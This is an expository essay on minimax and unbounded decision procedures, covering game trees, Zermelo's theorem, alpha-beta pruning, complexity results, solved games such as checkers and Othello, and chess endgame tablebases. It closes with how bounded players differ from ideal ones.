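# Minimax and other unbounded decision procedures, and the gap between them and bounded approximations

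## Game trees, strategies and limits on computation

Minimax is a procedure for choosing moves in a two-player game. It follows every possible line of play to its end, then works backwards from the results to find the best outcome a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. An ordinary computer can do this almost instantly for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). No computer has come close to doing it for chess, so people and programs that play chess look some way ahead, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and are sometimes wrong. Noughts and crosses can illustrate nearly all the terms needed to describe the gap between these two ways of playing.

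### The parts of a game

A *position* is the state of play at one moment, including everything that affects which moves may legally follow. In noughts and crosses, the marks on the nine squares are enough, because counting them shows whose turn it is. In chess, a position includes the pieces on the board, whose turn it is, and which special moves (castling, capturing en passant) are still available (Helmert, 2026, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides, University of Basel). A *legal move* turns one position into another as the rules permit. Play stops at a *final position*, where each player receives a *payoff*, a number that represents the result, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

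Helmert's formal definition of a game has seven items: a finite set of positions, a finite set of moves, a relation that fixes where each move leads, an initial position, a set of final positions, a payoff for each final position, and a function that gives whose turn it is in every other position. The definition leaves out how clever the players are, what they expect of each other and how long they have to think, so a procedure can work from the rules alone.

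A *game tree* starts from the initial position and has a line from each position to every position that one legal move can reach, until every line ends in a final position. In noughts and crosses, the empty board has nine lines below it, each of the nine resulting boards has eight, and the whole tree has 549,946 points. Only 5,478 different boards occur among them, because many orders of play lead to the same marks. In their textbook *Game Theory*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir therefore distinguish a board position from a *game situation*, which is the whole sequence of boards up to the present, and build their tree from situations. The difference can decide the result in chess, because a player may claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time, and the board alone does not show whether it has.

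One move by one player is a *ply*. Chess players often say "move" for a turn by each side, which makes two plies, so writers on search count in plies. A game of noughts and crosses lasts five to nine plies. The *branching factor* is the number of legal moves at a position, and for a whole game people usually quote a rough average. Helmert uses 35 for chess and 200 for Go. In noughts and crosses, the branching factor starts at nine and falls by one with every ply.

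Each path from the top of the tree to a final position is one complete game. *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* takes its title from the number of such paths. The first player wins 131,184 of them, the second player wins 77,904, and 46,080 end in draws. Its commentary treats these totals as support for the common feeling that starting is an advantage. They are weak support, because the count weights a game between careful players the same as one in which somebody overlooks an open row of two, and players who make no mistakes always draw. The totals also don't show where the good paths lie in the tree, which determines what a player can guarantee.

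### Strategies and guarantees

Suppose the first player in noughts and crosses plans to take the top left square, then the top middle, then the top right. This sequence of moves fails as soon as the opponent puts a nought in the top row. A *strategy* instead specifies a move for every position in which it might be the player's turn. Helmert gives the need for a strategy as one reason board games are hard. In an ordinary search problem, such as finding a route, a path to the goal is a solution, but in a game the opponent chooses every other move.

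Strategies can be very large even in small games. In noughts and crosses, the second player's strategy must include a reply to each of the nine opening moves. Each reply can go in any of eight free squares, so there are 8⁹ = 134,217,728 ways to choose the first replies alone. The definition that Maschler and colleagues use also covers situations that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Players don't have to write a strategy out as a table, though. Helmert notes that it usually takes the form of an algorithm that works out the next move when a position arises.

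One strategy for each side determines a complete game, so "guarantee" can be defined exactly. A player can guarantee a draw if they have one strategy that yields a draw or better against *every* strategy the opponent could use. Maschler and colleagues remark that anyone who could follow a strategy that guarantees a win would beat the world champion.

Noughts and crosses, chess and Go are all *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If one player's payoff is *u*, the other's is −*u*, so one number per final position describes the result for both players. Plus Magazine's *practice makes perfect* describes chess as a finite game without chance in which any advantage to one side is a detriment to the other. The three games also have *perfect information*, meaning that every player always knows the full position and all earlier moves. Backgammon has perfect information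 too, although it uses dice, but poker does not, because most of the shuffled deck is hidden from each player.

Maschler and colleagues rely on three conditions in their analysis of chess: the game is finite, it contains no element of chance, and each player knows all the moves made so far. The rules they list don't guarantee the first condition. After fifty turns without a capture or a pawn move, the player whose turn it is may request a draw, but if nobody requests one, play could in principle go on forever. They assume a limit on length anyway, and one of their exercises justifies the assumption. In the exercise, a shortened version of chess ends in a draw as soon as a position recurs, and an endless game of ordinary chess also counts as a draw. A player who can guarantee a win or a draw in the shortened game can then guarantee the same in ordinary chess.

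### Three kinds of ignorance

A player who does not know that diagonals count in noughts and crosses is ignorant of the rules, and has to ask, read or experiment to learn them, because thinking harder will not help. Suppose instead that both players know the rules but mark their moves on separate sheets, and an umpire tells them only whether a square is free. Each player is then ignorant of a hidden fact, the location of the other's marks. Players can infer more from the umpire's answers by thinking harder, but they cannot work out what those answers leave open.

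A player can also fail to work out the consequences of what he or she already knows. Suppose that in noughts and crosses the first player opens in the top left corner and the second player, who knows every rule and sees the whole board, replies in the bottom right. The first player takes the top right corner and threatens to complete the top row, so the second player must block in the top middle. The first player then takes the bottom left corner and threatens both the left column and the diagonal through the centre, and the second player can block only one of them. The second player had not worked out that the reply in the bottom right would lose five plies later.

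This condition is called *logical uncertainty*. *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains it with a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but does not know what the program outputs. Soares and Fallenstein held that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed.

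Of the three kinds of ignorance, only ignorance of consequences disappears with more computation. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon observed that an omniscient being would have no questions about computational efficiency, because it would know every consequence of its premises as soon as it had the premises, and computation only derives such consequences. He conceded in a footnote that he was ignoring the difference between deduction and induction. That concession covers the other two cases, because the rule about diagonals and the location of the hidden marks do not follow from anything the player knows.

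Game theorists have a standard way of turning ignorance of the rules into ignorance of a hidden fact. They call uncertainty about payoffs *incomplete information* and uncertainty about earlier actions *imperfect information*, and, as Ohio State University's *Bayesian Games* explains, John Harsanyi converted incomplete information into imperfect information by adding nature as an extra player. For the novice who is unsure about diagonals, the model begins with a coin toss that decides whether they count, and the novice does not see the coin. The doubt about the rules has become a doubt about an earlier move. (The device does require a list of the rules that might hold, and a novice may not have one.)

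Nothing similar works for ignorance of consequences. A coin toss cannot decide whether the reply in the bottom right corner loses, because the rules already determine the answer, and one side of the coin would stand for a contradiction. Standard probability theory doesn't help either, because it assumes a reasoner who knows everything that follows from his or her beliefs, a property that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call *logical omniscience*. Their example is Alexei, a video-game player who can hold a whole game in his mind. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, and he may press a button to find out, but for any given deterministic game he always knows which buttons produce which pictures. A chess grandmaster, by contrast, knows which game is being played but, like everyone else, cannot say whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or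 a draw.

### Unbounded and bounded procedures

An *unbounded procedure* is a fully specified procedure that gives the right answer if time and memory are unlimited. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on method in AI alignment theory, describes an imaginary programmer who builds a chess program around the "ideal goodness" of each move. The programmer finishes the code that displays the board and reads the user's input, but has nothing to put in the module that computes the goodness. "Play the best move" is also not fully specified, because it gives no method for finding that move. Exhaustive search, which Claude Shannon set out for chess in 1950, is fully specified. A competent programmer could write it in an afternoon, but no existing machine could finish running it.

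That machine would be absurdly large, but it could be finite, because minimax stops after a finite number of steps on any finite game. The essay also calls programs "unbounded" if, unlike minimax, they would need *hypercomputation*, meaning computation beyond what any ordinary computer could do even with endless time.

A *bounded procedure* must act within a fixed, realistic amount of time and memory. Minimax is bounded when the game is small enough for the machine, as noughts and crosses is for a laptop, but chess is too large and requires a different procedure. Simon called behaviour *substantively rational* when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions, so that the goals and the environment alone determine the right answer. He called it *procedurally rational* when it results from appropriate deliberation. He pointed out that substantive rationality in chess had proved out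 of reach for both people and computers. The expert players psychologists had studied seldom considered as many as a hundred branches before moving, relied on a large memory for familiar patterns of pieces, and stopped searching when a move seemed good enough.

Simon and Schaeffer (1992) argue in *The game of chess* that machines, too, play well by making the best use of limited computing power, whether they search a few variations deeply or many briefly, and that neither approach comes close to searching the whole tree. A player who stops searching before the end of the game needs an *evaluation function*, a rule that estimates the value of an unfinished position without further search, such as a count of each side's remaining pieces.

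### What unlimited computation does not include

Writers who assume unlimited computation often make other assumptions too. *unbounded analysis* lists four: the agent knows its environment perfectly, it can simulate that environment completely, it works in turns while the environment waits for it to finish, and the two exchange only observations and actions. The essay calls these assumptions "unrealism" and treats them separately from computing power. All four hold for minimax at noughts and crosses, so they are easy to mistake for a single assumption.

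These assumptions are easy to separate. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has more computing power than any physical computer could offer but starts out without knowing its environment. Demski and Garrabrant describe how it assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. A weekend chess player, by contrast, knows the rules completely but can compute very little. Complete simulation can fail even with unlimited computing power, because if two agents each try to predict the other by running the other's reasoning in full, neither ever finishes. A machine with unlimited time but ordinary speed also needs turns, so that the world doesn't change while it thinks, and only an infinitely fast machine could do without them.

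The easiest assumption to miss is that the player is separate from the game. In noughts and crosses, the opponent can only write a nought in a free square, so the first player need not consider whether the next move will affect their memory. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on, smaller than it and made of the same materials. More computing power would not separate Emmy from her world. According to *unbounded analysis*, nobody has even an unbounded solution for an agent that can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head.

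When a real agent does badly, lack of computation is only one of the possible causes. A chess program that loses a piece because it stopped searching one ply too soon needed more computation, but a faster processor would not have helped if it lost the piece because somebody had tampered with its memory. Chess is useful partly because it rules out most of the other causes. Both players know the rules, nothing on the board is hidden, and the pieces cannot interfere with anyone's thinking. A real player has everything minimax requires except enough computation to run it, and the clock is part of that limit. At least for games of this kind, there are therefore fairly clear answers to what the unbounded procedure achieves and how much of that a player can still achieve by approximating it.

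## What unbounded minimax computes and what it costs

### The value of a position

Minimax gives a number to every position in a game tree. The rules supply the numbers at the final positions, and every other number depends only on the numbers directly below it. All of them record the payoff to one player, whom textbooks call Max because Max wants the number to be high. The opponent is Min, who in a zero-sum game wants it low. The *minimax value* of a position *p*, written *v*(*p*), is

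- the payoff at *p*, if *p* is a final position;
- the largest value among the positions that one legal move reaches, if Max moves at *p*;
- the smallest value among those positions, if Min moves at *p*.

In a simple two-ply game, Max moves Left or Right, and Min then replies. Min's replies are worth 4 and 7 after Left, and 3 and 9 after Right. Min would choose the 4 after Left and the 3 after Right, so those positions are worth 4 and 3. Max takes the larger, so the game is worth 4 and minimax plays Left. Max can reach the 9, the best result in the tree, only if Min cooperates.

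Computing values in this way, from the final positions back to the first, is called *backward induction*. In a longer example from Helmert, the players start from the number 1 and take turns either adding one or squaring the number, keeping only the last digit. Play stops at 6 or 7, or after four plies, and Max receives the number reached. If Max opens by adding one, Min can turn the 2 into a 3 or a 4. From 4, Max squares to reach 6. From 3, Max adds one to make 4, and the lowest number Min can then reach is 5. If Max squared the 3 instead, Min could add one to the resulting 9 and reach 0. Min therefore prefers the 3, and the opening is worth 5. Squaring on the first move leaves the number at 1 and is worth only 3.

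Helmert's program for this calculation is a short function that calls itself on each successor of a position. It follows one line of play to its end, then returns, storing the best value so far at each level. It needs only enough memory for one line, however large the tree is, so the main constraint is time.

### Why the value is a guarantee

From every position *p* in a finite game with perfect information, Max has a strategy that guarantees at least *v*(*p*), and Min has a strategy that limits Max to at most *v*(*p*). The proof is by induction on the length of the longest line of play from *p*.

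If *p* is final, Max receives exactly *v*(*p*), so both claims are true. Now suppose that both are true for every position whose longest line is shorter than that of *p*, and that Max moves at *p*. Because *v*(*p*) is the largest of the successors' values, Max can move to a successor with that value and then follow the strategy that, by assumption, yields at least that much. Whichever successor *q* Max chooses, *v*(*q*) is no larger than *v*(*p*), and by assumption Min has a strategy from *q* that holds Max to *v*(*q*). Min can therefore hold Max to *v*(*p*) by following the strategy for whichever *q* arises. When Min moves at *p*, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

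No strategy can guarantee Max more than *v*(*p*), because Min's strategy holds Max to at most *v*(*p*). In the two-ply game, Max's strategy is to play Left. Min's strategy is to answer Left with the 4 and Right with the 3, so Max gets at most 4.

The proof requires the game to be finite so that the induction reaches the final positions. It requires perfect information so that Min can see which *q* has arisen. When a player cannot see this, as in poker, choosing moves at random can guarantee more than any fixed plan. The proof hardly needs the zero-sum condition. Max's guarantee holds whatever Min wants, and Min's holding strategy exists in any case, but Min has a reason to use it only if Max's loss is Min's gain.

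According to Helmert's summary of the result, Max obtains at least the computed value however Min plays, and exactly that value if Min plays perfectly. If Min carelessly answers Left with the 7, for example, Max gets 7. The common claim that minimax assumes a perfect opponent is therefore misleading, because the guaranteed minimum doesn't depend on how Min plays. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, recommend this kind of strategy when a player should assume nothing about the opponent, since any other strategy risks a lower payoff than the player could have secured.

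### What Zermelo proved

In chess, with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, the result means that exactly one of three things is true: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Many also credit him with the proof by backward induction, and *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) calls the whole procedure Zermelo's algorithm. Zermelo's paper, however, contains neither the procedure nor the proof.

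Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper and compared it with later accounts. Zermelo wanted to know whether the value of a position could be defined mathematically, without psychological notions such as a "perfect player". He considered games with finitely many positions but no stopping rule, and counted infinite play as a draw. He defined a position as won for White if the set of continuations containing a winning answer to everything Black might do is not empty. White can avoid defeat if a second set, defined the same way for answers that avoid defeat, is not empty. If both sets are empty, Black can force a win. Every position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw, but the theorem does not determine which of these the opening position is. Schwalbe and Walker correct the claim, made in one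 history of game theory, that Zermelo proved the first player cannot lose.

Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a forced win can take. He claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions in the game. He argued that in any longer win some position would occur twice, and White could have played the first time as it did the second. Dénes König pointed out in 1927 that this argument covers only the case where Black also plays the same way both times. Zermelo gave a new proof in an appendix to König's paper, and László Kalmár then showed that the original idea could be made to work, even for games with infinitely many positions.

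Backward induction came later. Schwalbe and Walker traced its first use in a proof to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, and the first link between Zermelo and induction to a 1953 paper by Harold Kuhn. The version now common in textbooks covers any finite game with perfect information, including games for more than two players whose interests only partly conflict. In these games it finds an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. With several opponents, an equilibrium guarantees a player much less than a minimax value does, because the player's result depends on what the others actually do.

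Zermelo knew that nobody could carry out the analysis for the whole of chess. He wrote that if somebody settled the opening position, chess "would of course lose the character of a game at all".

### Worst cases and averages

*Expectimax* is easy to confuse with minimax, partly because the arithmetic is so similar. It applies when chance, rather than an opponent, determines what happens next, and it takes an average weighted by probability where minimax takes the smallest value. If a fair coin chooses the second step of the two-ply game, Left is worth (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 and Right is worth (3 + 9)/2 = 6, so expectimax plays Right. Backgammon needs a maximum on Max's turns, a minimum on Min's and an average over the dice. The resulting value is what a player can guarantee on average over many games.

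Minimax also differs from expectimax in using only the order of the payoffs, not their sizes. If the 9 becomes 7.5, Right falls to 5.25 and expectimax switches to Left. Minimax plays Left in both cases, and would still do so if the 9 became a million. A chess player who uses minimax therefore doesn't have to decide how much better a win is than a draw.

The other rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s for choices under uncertainty, picks the option whose worst possible consequence is least bad, without using probabilities. If the weather determines the second step of the game, Wald's rule compares 4 with 3 and chooses Left, as minimax does, but the reason for choosing Left is weaker. Min gains from Max's loss and will choose the 3 after Right if Min sees it. The weather has no such motive, so a person who follows Wald's rule may give up a good chance of 9 to gain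 one unit in a case that may be unlikely. Standard objections that Wald's rule is too cautious therefore don't apply to minimax against an opponent who plays well, but they become relevant when the opponent plays badly.

A player may also have to choose between the two attitudes within one game. Mirrokni and colleagues study multiplayer games in which the order of moves is not fixed. In their model, a cautious player assumes that an adversary picks who moves next, while another player assumes that each mover is drawn at random. The two can make different decisions from the same game tree.

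### Moves of equal value

Minimax determines the value of a position, but several moves may share that value. If the 3 in the two-ply game were a 4, Left and Right would both be worth 4. Minimax would rank them equally, although a careless opponent might give Max 7 after Left and 9 after Right. Helmert's program replaces its stored move only when it finds a strictly better one, so it plays the first tied move in the list.

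In chess, with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, minimax assigns +1 both to an immediate checkmate and to a move that forces a win forty moves later. It may choose the slower win, and may do so again on its next move. If the game tree is finite, it will still win eventually, because it always stays in positions worth +1 and the game must end. If the program treats a repeated board as the same position and no rule limits the length of play, it may never win, because it can move a rook back and forth forever between winning positions.

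The problem is worse in a lost position, where every move is worth −1 and minimax may pick one that allows checkmate on the next ply when another would have delayed it for fifty plies. Zermelo's definition of "correct" play excluded both kinds of behaviour by counting only the continuations in which the winner wins as quickly as possible and the loser delays as long as possible.

The cause is that the payoffs do not mention length, so the simplest remedy is to change them. In a game that always ends within 999 plies, let a win after *n* plies be worth 1 − *n*/1000 and a loss −1 + *n*/1000. Every win still ranks above a draw and every loss below it, but minimax now prefers quick wins and slow losses. Designers of chess endgame tables, which store the results of completed analysis, do something similar by recording a distance along with the result. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement by the free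 chess site Lichess, explains three such distances:

- *depth to mate* counts moves to checkmate;
- *depth to conversion* counts moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win;
- *depth to zeroing* counts moves to checkmate, a capture or a pawn move, with the fifty-move rule taken into account.

These three measures can lead to different moves in the same won position. According to Lichess, only the last reliably avoids a draw under the fifty-move rule when the draw is avoidable, although following it means pushing pawns early in ways that human players find unnatural.

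Distances do not help a player choose among drawn positions, because neither side is approaching a win. *Ultra-strong* solutions choose among them by how hard an imperfect opponent will find them, which requires information beyond the rules. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) gives such a solution for the board game nine men's morris.

### The size of the tree

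If every position offers *b* moves and every game lasts *d* plies, the tree has *b*ᵈ final positions, and plain minimax visits all of them. For chess, Helmert uses a branching factor of 35 and 50 moves by each player, which gives 35¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁴. His estimate for Go is 200³⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁰. These figures count lines of play, which far outnumber distinct positions, as in noughts and crosses. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁰ reachable positions.

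A program can therefore save work by storing each position's value and looking it up when the position recurs, but this requires a very large memory. A value stored for one line of play may also be wrong for another that reaches the same board, because a draw by repetition depends on earlier moves. Programmers call this the *graph-history interaction* problem, and the team that later solved checkers had to develop an improved algorithm for it.

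### Alpha-beta pruning

Much of the tree cannot affect the minimax value, and *alpha-beta pruning* skips such parts. It keeps two bounds as it searches: alpha, the payoff Max can already secure elsewhere in the tree, and beta, the payoff Min can already hold Max to. When a position's value can no longer fall between them, the search stops examining that position.

In the original two-ply game, the steps are as follows.

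1. The search examines Left and finds replies worth 4 and 7. Left is worth 4, so alpha becomes 4.
2. It turns to Right and finds the reply worth 3. Min can choose that reply, so Right is worth at most 3.
3. Max already has 4 and will not play Right, so the search stops without looking at the last reply.

The last reply is worth 9, but Left would be the better move whatever that reply was worth. This kind of pruning is exact, unlike an evaluation function.

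How many positions the search can skip depends on the order in which it examines them. If it starts with Right, it finds the value 3. When it then reaches the 4 after Left, it still has to examine the 7, because a reply below 3 there would make Right the better move, so it examines all four final positions. In Helmert's number game, a search that always tries adding one before squaring examines 7 of the 15 final positions.

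James Slagle and John Dixon showed in 1969 that even in the best case the search must examine at least *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ + *b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ − 1 final positions, where the brackets round *d*/2 down and up. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the trees that reach this minimum in 1975. The formula counts the final positions needed to prove both halves of the guarantee. Proving that Max can secure the value requires one good move at each of Max's turns and every reply by Min, which leaves *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ final positions if Max moves first. Proving that Min can prevent more requires one good move at each of Min's turns and every move by Max, which leaves *b*^⌈*d*/2⌉. The formula subtracts 1 because the line in which both play their chosen moves is counted twice. In the two-ply game, Max's strategy leads to the final positions worth 4 and 7 and Min's to those worth 4 and 3, so the search must examine three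 final positions.

With 35 moves per position and six plies, the full tree has 1,838,265,625 endings. Alpha-beta examines only 85,749 of them in the best case, when it searches the best moves first. This roughly halves the exponent, so a program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. In practice the program has to guess which moves are best, because knowing for certain would require having already solved the game. In 1973, Samuel Fuller, John Gaschnig and James Gillogly ran simulations with randomly assigned payoffs and estimated that the number of endings alpha-beta examines grows by a factor of about *b* to the power 0.72 per ply. For *b* = 35, that is a factor of 13, compared with 35 for plain minimax and about 6 in the best case. Practical programs order their moves much better than chance.

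A person who has found one good reply to a bad move seldom looks for another. *Alpha Beta*, a page on a chess programming site, quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that alpha-beta pruning, which works the same way, is characteristic of human play, but that early chess programmers, including Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, did not notice it.

Searching the whole of chess is infeasible even in the best case, when alpha-beta pruning halves the exponent. A tree with 10¹⁵⁴ endings would still require examining about 10⁷⁷ positions, which would take some 3 × 10⁵¹ years at 10¹⁸ positions a second.

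### Whether a shortcut could exist

These numbers measure how much computation it takes to search the tree, but a game with a large tree may still be easy. Aviezri Fraenkel makes this point with nim, in which players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Even a nim game of moderate size has more possible moves than chess. Yet a player can tell who is winning without searching the tree, by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Fraenkel asks whether chess too might have an easy strategy that people have not yet found.

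The main evidence against this comes from chess on larger boards. Any single board has a finite number of positions, so in principle a program could look up every answer in a finished table. Theorists therefore study generalised chess, in which the board grows to *n* × *n* squares, with more pieces, and ask how the time needed grows with *n*. As *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) recounts, Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White has a forced win in this game is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means that a program can solve the problem in exponential time, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of *n*, so generalised chess has none either. Unlike many hardness results, this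 one does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

If the question is only whether White can force a win within *k* moves, where *k* grows no faster than a power of *n*, the problem becomes *PSPACE-complete*, as James Storer showed in 1983. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a power of *n*. Depth-first minimax stays within that limit here because it stores one line at a time and the lines are now short. Most researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to take more than polynomial time too, but nobody has proved it.

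*Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, a catalogue of such results, describes ordinary chess as a finite game and applies EXPTIME-completeness only to the version on *n* × *n* boards. It also lists *n* × *n* checkers as EXPTIME-complete, which J. M. Robson proved in 1984. These theorems rule out a short rule, like the one for nim, that works on boards of every size. A rule that works only on the 8 × 8 board remains possible, though nobody has offered a reason to expect one.

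Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between the size of a game's tree and the size of its rules. Minimax visits each position once, so it takes little computation relative to the size of a tree that is already written out. The same calculation is enormous relative to the size of the rules, which for chess fit on a few pages. A player starts with the rules, so the second measure is the one that matters in practice.

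### Games that people have solved

Researchers distinguish three degrees of solution. In an *ultra-weakly solved* game, they know the value of the starting position but may not know a strategy that achieves it. Hex, for example, is a win for the first player, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. In a *weakly solved* game, they also know a strategy that achieves the value from the starting position. In a *strongly solved* game, they know the value of every position that can arise.

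| Game | Positions | Result of perfect play | State of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | Weakly solved, 2007 |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ | Draw | Weakly solved, 2023 |
| Chess with 7 pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Depends on the position | Complete tables |
| Chess with 8 pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | Depends on the position | Tables for 1.3% of positions, 2026 |
| Chess from the start | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | Unknown | Unsolved |

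*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) announced that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, as grandmasters had long believed. The project began in 1989. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the value of all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with ten pieces or fewer, and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. Its programs also built a proof forwards from the starting position until the lines of play reached the database. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the number of pieces falls quickly and the lines reach the database fairly soon.

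Neither a database nor a search would have been enough alone. The team estimated that a database of all positions would have filled about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, and that a search without a database would have had to examine about 10²¹ positions, under assumptions they called unreasonably optimistic. The forward search in the proof examined about 10¹⁴. Faster hardware also helped. The eight-piece databases took seven years to compute, finishing in 1996, and recomputing them in 2001 took a month.

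Othello has far more positions than checkers, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that it too is a draw. Takizawa began with the 2,958,551 distinct positions that have 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, and used an existing Othello program, Edax, to estimate the result of each. From these he picked 2,587 whose estimated results, if correct, would prove the draw. To check those estimates, he used Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which meant searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total. He used a company supercomputer for work that, at the speed he gives for Edax, would take a single 3 GHz processor core roughly 1,300 years.

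Edax's estimates guided the proof but did not replace any of it. Much of the computation went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, and Takizawa insists that one cannot skip them and still claim a solution. The estimates were sometimes systematically wrong, especially for positions that rarely occur in real games.

Both results depend on very long computations, in which hardware or programming errors are possible. Schaeffer and colleagues verified their results and had parts of the work independently checked, while Takizawa used error-correcting memory and released his programs and data. Both also argued that an isolated error deep in the tree would be very unlikely to change the value at the top. This is plausible for random faults, but less so for a systematic mistake in the program.

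A weak solution guarantees less than unbounded minimax does. Minimax computes a new value at every position, so if the opponent blunders from a draw into a loss, minimax finds the winning moves and plays them. The checkers proof may not contain the winning moves after such an error, because proving the draw does not require them. Takizawa likewise does not guarantee that his program will exploit a blunder, and he proposes the term *semi-strong* for a solution that always would.

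The amount of work also varies a lot between games of similar size. Gardner's chess, a form of chess on a 5 × 5 board, has a search space of the same order as that of checkers. Like checkers, it is a draw, and *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives a proof that a person can check by hand. The proof consists of one drawing strategy for White and one for Black, the same two parts that make up alpha-beta's best case. Most of the computation ran on ordinary laptops.

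### Chess in 2026

Full-size chess remains unsolved from its starting position. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that the number of positions in checkers is roughly the square root of the number in chess. Takizawa thought chess might be the next major game to be solved, but doubted that faster computers would be enough without new theory.

In chess, people have completed the minimax computation only for endgames. To build an endgame table, a program starts from checkmates and other known results and works backwards, marking a position as won if some move leads to a win and as lost if every move leads to a loss for the player who makes it. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set for seven pieces, including kings, according to revoof's announcement *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. ChessBase's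 *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that the set takes up more than 18 terabytes, compared with about 140 for an earlier set from 2012.

In February 2026, Lichess put online a partial set of eight-piece tables computed by Marc Bourzutschky. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote unless something is captured first. This restriction makes the calculation much smaller because it doesn't require tables for all the positions that promotions could otherwise produce. The set fills 63 tebibytes and holds about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions, which is 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in actual games.

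One of them comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish convincingly that Black's only drawing move on move 66 was a bishop retreat to the corner, which a single lookup in the table now confirms.

Lichess does not expect complete eight-piece tables in the near future. ChessBase, in *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases*, gave an expected size of more than 700 terabytes, but the full set would need over 5,000 terabytes if the rest compressed only as well as the Lichess files. De Man has written a program that could in principle compute the full set on ordinary hardware. In the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, where he posts as syzygy, he wrote that he did not see this happening before the end of 2030. Koistinen estimated in the same thread in May 2026 that each table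 would take five hours and all of them about three years, using 150 large disks and counting only White's wins. De Man replied that five hours was far too optimistic, although Koistinen had also overestimated the number of tables.

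## Which difficulties unlimited computation removes

In late 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a note on chess in which he called minimax incomplete because it ignores the possibility that the opponent knows something the player does not. He listed five habits of good players that he thought minimax left out. They suspect a hidden tactic when the opponent makes a surprisingly bad move, and they think more highly of the opponent after a surprisingly good one. When behind, they look for sharp, complicated positions in the hope of a mistake. When ahead, they prefer solid positions, even if that narrows their lead. In either case, they try to identify the opponent's style and exploit it.

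A commenter replied that Ngo seemed to be solving a different problem, and that none of this should be an obstacle for unbounded minimax unless Ngo meant bounded approximations. Ngo agreed that "incomplete" was the wrong word. He revised his text to claim only that good chess strategy for bounded agents has elements that minimax cannot account for.

The reply was three sentences long. Written out as an argument, it has four steps:

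1. The player knows the rules and the current position completely.
2. The player computes the whole game tree below that position.
3. The resulting value holds against every strategy the opponent could use.
4. Therefore no fact about the opponent's skill, knowledge or intentions can lower the player's guarantee.

The proof by induction established step 3 for every strategy the opponent might use. An opponent's thoughts affect a game of chess only through moves, and any rule for choosing moves is a strategy. The proof therefore covers a grandmaster, a beginner and an opponent who has read the player's program. In the two-ply game, Min's replies are worth 4 and 7 after Left and 3 and 9 after Right, so Max could announce Left in advance and still receive at least 4.

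A machine built in 1914 already had this kind of guarantee. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes the device, which the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo constructed to play the ending of king and rook against king. It forced checkmate within a few moves however its human opponent played. The ending is simple enough not to need a search, so the machine followed explicit rules, which made no reference to the opponent's ability.

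### Where the argument fails

Suppose Max does not know that the rules allow Min a third reply to Left, worth 0. Max searches the tree without that reply, finds the value 4 and plays Left. Min can now hold Max to 0, although Right would have guaranteed 3. Max calculated correctly, but for a different game. The opponent's knowledge also matters again, because an opponent who does not know about the third reply will not use it. A chess beginner who does not know about en passant captures is in the same situation.

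In chess, step 1 is safe because the list of legal moves is complete. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates this with a novice who plays a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. Few situations outside games have a complete list of possible actions.

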